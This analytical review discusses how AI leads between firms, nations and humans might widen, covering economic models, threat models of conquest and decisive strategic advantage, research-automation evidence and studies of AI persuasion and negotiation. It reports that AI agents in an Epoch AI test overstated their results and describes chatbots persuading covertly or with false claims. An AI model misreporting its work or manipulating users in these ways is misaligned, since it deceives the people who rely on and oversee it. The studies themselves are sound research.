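Elo ratings have no upper limit, and in board games they rise steadily as developers add computing power for training. This mathematics therefore suggests that a frontier system should pull away, but the gap on Arena has narrowed. One explanation is that the followers haven't had fixed budgets. Another is that human voters may not notice which of two very good answers is better, which would keep the ratings close even if one model had become much more capable.

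Two of the assumptions matter a lot for competition between companies. Fogelson and colleagues assume that improvements in chips and methods reach everyone, but a leader that keeps its discoveries secret could stay ahead for longer, especially if its own AI speeds up its research. They also leave out rewards that depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer wins it however small its lead becomes.

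### Two leading firms or a commodity

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures for the AI market by whether models become interchangeable and how much it costs to build a competitive one.

| | Little money needed | A great deal of money needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI |
| **Models not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |

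In Generic AI, models become like medicines whose patents have expired, and the profits move to companies that build products with them. Brent Crude AI resembles the oil business, in which the product is the same everywhere but only giant companies can afford to drill. In Specialized Frontiers, private data gives different developers lasting leads in particular fields. In Big AI, each generation of models costs more than the last, and other developers cannot match the best ones. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the leading AI companies, and that suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios.

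Pejic expects something close to Big AI, with just two winners, Anthropic and Google. Pejic argues that in frontier AI, money often translates directly into better models. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market listing, and Google has its own chips, cloud and products. OpenAI has much larger losses and might have to list at a valuation below its last private one, so it could run short of money to compete.

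This account of who can raise money is plausible, but it may dismiss the other companies too early. ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Although OpenAI overtook no rival in 2026, it didn't permanently lose to one either, and its revenue almost tripled. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience describes as Meta's first model to join those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier. Meta's case also shows that a frontier model isn't enough, because the company has no cloud business or business sales force to sell one through.

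*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argues instead that open models have reached frontier performance, that the cost of running them is approaching zero, and that heavy spending on training therefore gives no lasting protection from competitors. One of its better pieces of evidence is that OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by improving the later stages of training.

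Grogan was right about the pressure on prices but seems to have underestimated what customers would pay for the best models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $17 billion by the third quarter. If its models had been a commodity, most of its customers could have bought something nearly as good for much less. The cost of running models has also not approached zero for companies that are short of chips.

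Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) takes a middle position, comparing AI to cloud computing, where several companies can succeed but only if they can keep making enormous investments. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. Training and serving a frontier model costs too much for most companies, but at least four have reached the frontier, and their ranking keeps changing.

Several of Gahntz's futures may also coexist in different parts of the market. The quality of an email summary has an upper limit, so many models can write one well enough and customers can choose the cheapest. A software project that would take a team several months has no obvious limit of this kind, and a customer may pay a high price for the only model that can finish it. As cheap models improve, they will become able to complete today's difficult projects, and a leading developer will have to keep finding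 harder ones that people will pay for.

That need for new revenue makes any lead less likely to be permanent. In Fogelson and colleagues' calculation, the frontier developer triples its spending every year, which no company can do for long unless its income grows nearly as fast. Anthropic's income grew that fast in 2026, but it still made an operating loss in the third quarter, and OpenAI's loss was 24 times as large. If customers are satisfied with cheaper models before the next generation is ready, the leaders may have to slow their spending, and their advantage in computing power could shrink.

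## Two national blocs and an AI lead that feeds itself

A country can fund AI from its whole economy, whereas an AI company needs customers who will pay for each new generation of models. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the country can spend more on AI, and a small national lead might then widen every year without anyone winning a decisive contest.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tries to work out when this would happen. The report models a leading bloc and a following one, each a country or an alliance, in a world where AI can do any work that people can do. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance. It is an economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it doesn't imply that the leader can coerce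 anyone.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The technology gap, $\Delta x$, is how much more each unit of labour produces in the leading bloc, whether a person or an AI does the work. The deployment gap, $\Delta z$, is how much more labour the leader gets by deploying AI. The hardware gap, $\Delta h$, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

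The leader begins with a head start in all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change at the rates

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \lambda_z\Delta z + \rho\,\Delta x - \tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \lambda_h\Delta h + \mu\,\Delta y$$

where $\Delta y$ is the income gap and time is in years.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
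|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$ | How fast the technology gap grows (if positive) or fades (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider use of AI improves the technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
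| $\mu$ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly scarce hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A $\lambda_x$ of −0.14 means that the technology gap halves in five years if nothing maintains it. The $\lambda$ terms therefore represent most of the effect of diffusion, which happens through copying, licensing, imitation and the follower's own efforts.

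The "min" and "max" terms keep the leader from running more AI than its hardware allows. Hardware counts as scarce in this model only when the leader's deployment gap is wider than its hardware gap. Otherwise it counts as ample, even if both blocs are equally short of chips.

When investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is $\Delta x+\Delta z$, or $\Delta x+\Delta h$ if hardware is scarce. When investment is slow, only 70% of that gap appears at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds up other capital.

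### The threshold between fading and growing

If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough for the technology gap to grow by itself. Sytsma uses a positive $\lambda_x$ to represent an intelligence explosion, and in the simulations it always makes the lead grow.

A lead can also grow when $\lambda_x$ is negative. Suppose hardware is ample. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of $\rho/|\lambda_z|$, because at that size the deployment gap fades as fast as better technology adds to it. A deployment gap of 1 can likewise sustain a technology gap of $\beta/|\lambda_x|$. Going once round the loop therefore multiplies the original gap by $\beta\rho/(\lambda_x\lambda_z)$, and the lead grows if this is more than 1, or

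$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

When hardware is scarce, more deployment requires more hardware, so the loop has to run through income and investment. With quick investment, the lead then grows if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

Sytsma illustrates these thresholds with several invented settings. In the "development flywheel", all three gaps fade quickly ($\lambda_x=\lambda_z=\lambda_h=-0.2$), but experience and deployment strongly reinforce each other ($\beta=\rho=0.9$, with $\mu=0.1$). In the "stable gap", the gaps fade more slowly (all three at −0.15), but the reinforcement is much weaker ($\beta=0.2$, $\rho=0.4$, $\mu=0.05$). The results below come from putting these values into the two inequalities and solving the equations for the long-run rate of change.

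| Setting | Hardware | Reinforcement | Fading | What happens to the gap's logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | Ample | 0.81 | 0.04 | Doubles every year |
| Development flywheel | Scarce | 0.09 | 0.02 | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | Ample | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Doubles every 5 years |
| Stable gap | Scarce | 0.010 | 0.015 | Halves every 32 years |

The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. If the leader got plenty of chips, the same lead would start to grow. Scarce hardware greatly slows this feedback loop but doesn't stop it, because the leader's extra income buys hardware that the follower can't afford.

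Doubling the logarithm of a ratio squares the ratio. If two blocs have incomes of 101 and 100, their income ratio is 1.02 after one doubling, 1.37 after five, and 163 after nine. In the flywheel setting, nine doublings take about nine years with ample hardware and forty with scarce hardware. If the richer bloc instead grew a constant 1% a year faster, it would need 463 years to become a hundred times as rich. The gap grows faster in Sytsma's model because the leader's growth advantage increases as the gap widens.

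### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows what most of these numbers should be, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade. These four rows show the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but to less than 100-fold in 20 years | Gap reaches 100-fold in 20 years |
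|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Across all eight combinations, about a fifth of the runs converged and about half reached a hundredfold income gap. Starting from equal incomes, a gap that large requires the leader's income to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's for twenty years. In the runs between these two outcomes, the leader was on average only 30% richer at the end, so a growing lead may still be unimportant for decades.

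A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how often the gap closed. The strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows, while the size of the initial lead affects how soon a growing gap becomes extreme.

These head starts were also fairly large. A typical six-month head start makes the leader's technology about 28% better and its income about 65% higher before any feedback begins.

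Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Of the rest, 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware and only 2 through the development flywheel alone. Flywheels tended to run into a hardware limit, after which they needed reinvestment to continue. The summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one.

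### Why "half" is not a forecast

Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive. Each positive draw is an intelligence explosion by definition, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how likely one is. They are more informative about what happens after one. About 78% of the runs with a positive $\lambda_x$ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative one, and more than half of the negative runs converged.

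Readers can combine those two figures with their own estimate of how likely a technology lead is to feed itself.

| Chance that $\lambda_x$ is positive | Resulting chance of a hundredfold gap in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Even these numbers depend on how large $\lambda_x$ is when it is positive, and the upper limit of 0.50 is weakly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, then supposes that automating research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Quadrupling the rate adds three times its original value, so the result is $0.25\times0.5\times3\times1.4$, or about 0.53. If only a twentieth of the speed-up stayed with the leader,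 the result would be about 0.1.

The calculation also seems to estimate the wrong quantity. It estimates how fast a gap would open each year, but $\lambda_x$ is that speed divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. For a leader who is 10% ahead, a $\lambda_x$ of 0.5 adds only about 5 percentage points to the lead in the first year. The estimate may therefore understate how fast an explosion would begin and overstate how fast it would end.

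Sytsma lists several other simplifications. In the model, copying doesn't get easier as the gap widens, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. If copying did get easier, the gap might settle at a very large but finite size. Sytsma also leaves out alliances and most trade, and assumes that the leader can keep its AI under control. In a version where AI can't fully replace people, Sytsma found that a lead can still grow, but feedback through deployment is weaker while human work remains important.

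### How much a follower could do

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. The more effective of two policies, "full-stack denial", tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its chips, supply chains and construction. A strong version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of the cases with one.

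The second figure partly reflects how Sytsma defined the policy. Even the strong version lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, which can't make much difference when $\lambda_x$ averages about 0.25 in an explosion. A policy that stopped the leader's research from feeding itself would do much better, though it is hard to see how a follower could impose one without force.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because when the follower waits for a fivefold gap, a weak policy succeeds 30% of the time and a strong one 93%. Denying chips may also be harder in practice than in the model, because today's follower would have to deny them to a country whose companies design most of the best ones.

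### Secrets, speed and Kokotajlo's mistake

A sceptic can accept this algebra and still doubt that any leader could keep its technology from spreading while progress is gradual. In 2019, Kokotajlo tried to answer this doubt by arguing that a lead of a few years or months might be enough to conquer the world.

Kokotajlo imagined many projects that each choose whether to publish a discovery or hoard it. Every project can use the public discoveries, but only the leader can also use the leader's secrets, so it can stay ahead even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than spying and leaks would, because people would still be doing the leaking. Even with spies inside the American bomb project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but an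 entire economy leaks more than one AI project does.

The mistake, which Kokotajlo later found, was to overlook that AI would shorten the leader's existing lead along with the lead needed for conquest. Suppose the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, so its rivals are three years behind. Conquest would require a thirty-year lead, or 3,000 ideas. AI then makes everyone ten times as fast. Rivals can now work through 3,000 ideas in three years, so a three-year lead would be enough, which is what the leader had before the speedup. But rivals can also rediscover the leader's 300 secrets in less than four months, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

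The leading project could build up the rest by keeping its own ideas secret. If it produces a tenth of the 1,000 new ideas each year and shares none of them, collecting another 2,700 will take 27 years, even if no rival rediscovers any. So the project's share of the world's research matters more than the speed of research, and faster progress helps only if it also raises that share.

This correction weakens the case for a company more than the case for a country, because a country can account for much of the world's research and can order its laboratories to stop publishing. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano, who had opposed the original argument, as agreeing that a major power might pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo argued that a company that could gain control of its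 government through lobbying and persuasion might not need to fight it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without conquering anyone. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI can do all kinds of work, including physical work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Davidson expects growth to keep getting faster as a result, although most economists don't expect AI to speed it up much. A simple equation for such growth is

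$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ sets the pace. A larger economy grows faster, because it has more to invest. Suppose two countries that don't trade or share technology start at 101 and 100, with $k$ chosen so that both grow by about 1% in the first year.

| Year | Larger economy's output relative to the smaller one's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 |
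| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 1.11 |
| 98 | 1.98 |
| 99 | 101 |

The gap between the two economies barely seems to change for ninety years and then grows very quickly, even though the smaller country is about a year behind the whole time. The ratio of their outputs at any moment is roughly the factor by which the smaller one will grow over the next year. A one-year lead therefore means a 2% gap if economies grow by 2% a year, and a hundredfold gap if they double every eight weeks. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks.

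A hundredfold income gap can therefore coexist with a lead of a year or less. If growth later slows because technology hits its limits, the follower reaches the same income a year after the leader, and the gap closes. The lead has a lasting effect only if the leader uses that year to do something the follower can't undo.

Davidson suggests that the leading country could seize resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead after losing its technological lead. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources, since other countries would have good reason to resist.

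Trade makes it harder to get that far ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries had similar AI and traded with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the American one. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that a country leading in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

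No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also be expensive. Davidson imagines output falling by two thirds everywhere. The largest economy would still be the largest, and it would recover quickly if its output was doubling every few weeks. It could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside whichever country leads. The most profitable use for American AI might be to tell workers in Germany how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but this would make its own companies poorer and might let a rival take the business.

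Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. This seems right about what such a country would need, but it means the result depends on politics as much as on growth. An alliance would have to stay united against its own companies' interests, perhaps for years, and each member might fear that a majority of the alliance would later leave it behind in the same way.

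### Different leaders in different contests

Sytsma and Davidson both start with one side ahead. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks the United States and China may each lead in different things. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he describes separate contests over who has the best models, who has the most computing power, whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and who puts AI into robots, factories and weapons. In an earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to integrate AI into national security organisations and one to integrate it into the economy.

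American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race*. But Chinese models are cheaper and only slightly worse for most ordinary uses. In December 2025, President Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and apply AI to physical industry.

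If the United States led in technology by 10% and China led in deployment by 10%, Sytsma's equations imply that both leads would almost disappear within two years, given feedback as strong as in the development flywheel with ample hardware. China's wider use of AI would improve its technology and shrink the American lead, while America's better technology would widen its use of AI and shrink China's lead.

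That balance is fragile. If America led by 12% in technology and China by 10% in deployment, most of both leads would vanish at first, but the small remaining difference would then double every year in America's favour. Kahl's outcome is therefore most stable if the feedback is weak, or if strength in one area does little to help in another. Kahl argues for the second condition, since he says an edge in one area doesn't automatically carry over.

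The sevenfold American lead in computing power is much larger than the American lead in models, so it hasn't yet turned into a comparable lead in technology. But in Sytsma's model, it would let the United States expand its use of AI a great deal before hardware held it back, and with ample hardware, even the settings that otherwise keep the gap stable produce a growing lead.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

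All these arguments depend heavily on how much AI now speeds up its own development. The evidence from late 2026 points in two directions.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its mistakes. The agents had never seen it, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

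This evidence covers only one method and a few models, and models might have done better on a different problem. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate study that July, in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

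A month after Epoch AI's test, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used estimates by METR to reach a very different conclusion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which the forecasters take to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

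Both findings can be true. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time in a research project and choosing what to try takes the other 40%. If AI makes the engineering three times as fast, the project goes 1.7 times as fast, even if people still come up with every important idea. But even if AI did the engineering instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up choosing what to try as well, which Epoch AI's agents did badly.

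The estimate of 1.7 is also uncertain, since METR's range was wide and the share due to AI was a guess. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Google's published assessment, its Gemini 4 Argon model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of those thresholds by the end of 2027.

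Faster research doesn't by itself widen a lead, because rivals have AI too. If Anthropic's AI makes its research 1.7 times as fast and a close rival's makes its research 1.6 times as fast, Anthropic gains only about five weeks of progress on the rival each year, measured at the pre-AI pace. In Sytsma's terms, $\lambda_x$ depends on the difference between the two speeds, after subtracting whatever the follower copies. METR estimated only one company's pace, so its estimate is decent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research but weak evidence that $\lambda_x$ is positive.

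If the forecasters are right about 2027, that difference could soon become much larger. A leader whose AI can do all of its research might compete for some months against rivals who still need people for 40% of theirs.

### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI echoed the call for a slower pace but gave no details.

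In a response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The difference is probably due largely to Anthropic continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. Losing a full six weeks of progress would matter a great deal if AI leads were already compounding quickly, but on this estimate a leader can delay one large training run without losing much of its lead. The estimate also implies that the delay gives everyone else hardly any more time to prepare.

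The 14-day wait could eventually matter more, because it interrupts the loop itself. If new models arrive every 60 days, Anthropic's researchers will be using the previous model about a quarter of the time. If new models ever arrive every 14 days, the researchers will always be one model behind. A company that made this promise alone would then give a growing advantage to any rival that hadn't made it.

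### Using a lead before it disappears

If followers are only months behind, a leader's power depends on what it can do in those months. A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 suggests what that might be. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

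Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. (Four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, about the lattice methods behind some of the newer standards, are a separate matter.)

A government that could secretly read its rivals' messages might learn their military plans, negotiating positions and AI system designs. It could also decrypt old messages it had intercepted and stored, which its rivals couldn't protect by changing their encryption algorithms later. This is one way a lead of a few months could have effects that last for years. No public evidence shows that anyone has used these particular weaknesses, or that they are serious enough to use in this way.

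The same events suggest that such a lead would be short. Two companies made discoveries of this kind at about the same time, so neither had much of a lead over the other. Once a company announces that the weaknesses exist, everyone else also knows they are worth looking for. Davidson similarly argues that rivals found OpenAI's o1 easier to reproduce after OpenAI published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. The victims can also defend themselves by changing algorithms. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own moves in the first half of 2027.

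If Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models applied here, a Chinese developer might make the same discoveries by about July 2027, shortly after the two companies expect to have switched. Many other organisations will probably take longer to switch, and those that do would be exposed to China as well as the United States. Epoch's average may understate the American lead, since it covers only released models and the companies were testing unreleased ones.

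A government that can read an enemy's messages is still far from controlling that enemy. Even with a nuclear monopoly, the United States found it hard to make other countries obey. A government that exploited a secret weakness in cryptography too openly would also alert the target, which could then change its codes. To turn a seven-month lead into lasting dominance, a government would probably need several such advantages at once, and would have to decide to use them while still unsure how long they would last.

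## AI systems competing with people

When AI systems compete with people, how much people lose depends on the kind of contest as well as on how far ahead the AI is. Chess programs have outplayed every human for about twenty years without gaining control of anything, but a much smaller lead in persuasion could decide an election.

### Chess and the people who still play it

A chess game gives the better player dozens of chances to gain a little ground. Suppose each move improves one player's position by one unit, and a player who gets $k$ units ahead wins. If the better player gains the unit with probability $p$, that player's chance of winning the game is

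$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If $p$ is 55% and a player needs a lead of eight units to win, the better player wins 83% of games, and games last about 53 moves on average. If a lead of one unit were enough, the better player would win only 55%. The weaker player does better in real chess, where they can often hold on for a draw.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by just 3½ points to 2½. The best chess programs now have ratings of about 3,600, about 700 above the highest rating any person has reached. Programs mostly play each other, so the two rating scales don't match exactly, but a player rated 700 above an opponent would be expected to score about 98 points in 100 games.

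Chess programs' enormous capability lead over people has produced almost no power gap. People still win all the prize money at human tournaments because the organisers don't let programs enter. A defeated player also starts the next game with a full set of pieces, whereas a defeated army may have no tanks left. But excluding programs protects people only where someone can tell the two apart and wants to keep the programs out.

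### Persuasion by open argument

Elections have no such rule about who may talk to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds better than experts could. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved the ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

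| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

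The debaters, the best of whom could win £1,000, had chosen the topics. Their coaching tool showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

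The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from how fast it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the debaters. The limit cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So a threefold lead in claims made the AI only about 1.4 times as persuasive, an amplification of roughly 0.3. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

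In a vote, this modest lead can decide the outcome. In the experiments, 48% of people who started out opposed to a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Suppose 52,000 people in a town oppose a new tram line and 48,000 support it, and the campaign for the tram can hold long conversations with a tenth of its opponents. If it uses the AI and persuades 48% of them, it wins over 2,496 people and the tram passes, but if it uses human persuaders who succeed with 30%, it wins over 1,560 and the tram fails.

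This calculation ignores people who would have changed their minds anyway, and it assumes the vote comes straight after the conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the campaign's gains faded that much before polling day, neither persuader would win enough votes to save the tram.

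AI was also better at persuading people to give away money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on how participants responded to a new request.

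### Persuasion by stealth

All these participants had agreed to a long conversation about a topic someone else had chosen, which voters may be less willing to do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade.

Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, users in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against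 their view.

| | Shift on the full attitude scale, in standard deviations | Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift could be due to chance, though the result on the full scale probably wasn't. Part of the problem was that after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of a basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention.

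Low exposure can't explain most of the difference. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for each, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

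The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If that effect faded as much as the ones Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would shrink from 21 points to about three. A chatbot company could also keep persuading users covertly for years, although the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting to change many minds would have to argue openly, which regulators could more easily stop and customers might resent.

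### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasters have mostly gained from AI that is good at their job. The US National Hurricane Center has used Google DeepMind's hurricane model since June 2025, and the model predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic storms better than the traditional physics-based models did.

Suppose the official forecast would be off by 200 miles and the model's by 140. A forecaster who uses the model can warn the right towns sooner. The towns benefit and the forecaster doesn't have to lose, because forecasting, unlike chess or an election, has no prize that goes only to the best.

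The center still decides which warnings to issue, but that control may weaken in practice as the models improve. If forecasters who overrule the model are usually wrong, they have good reason to stop, and after some years they may approve its forecasts without much thought. The government might also decide that it needs fewer forecasters.

### Bargaining through AI agents

Negotiators cooperate to find a good deal and compete over how to divide it, so a person whose AI agent is better than the other side's could gain from a better deal or from a larger share of it.

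*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents that bargained for companies in a supply chain, where each side had private information. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. For every $100 the two sides could have gained by trading, the agents secured about $95. But they took three rounds on average, and the delay reduced this to about $66. Perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25 rounds and kept $96.

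More capable models secured more of the available gains, though the difference was much less clear after accounting for losses from delay. They were also better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. The risk of such a contract is greatest for someone with a weak agent. For example, a supplier whose goods cost $80 each to make loses $5 on each one if its agent agrees to sell them for $75 each.

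Understanding the other side in a negotiation seems to help less than one might expect. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this and considered it early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals.

Suppose early delivery is worth $20 to a buyer and costs the seller $5. A shrewd agent for the seller would charge an extra $12 for it, leaving the seller $7 better off and the buyer $8 better off. An agent that simply offers what the buyer wants might include it for free, so the buyer gains $20 and the seller loses $5. The agents in the experiment often made such concessions without getting enough in return. When Cosentino and colleagues made the agents state what they wanted in exchange before each offer, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the final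 deals were no more efficient.

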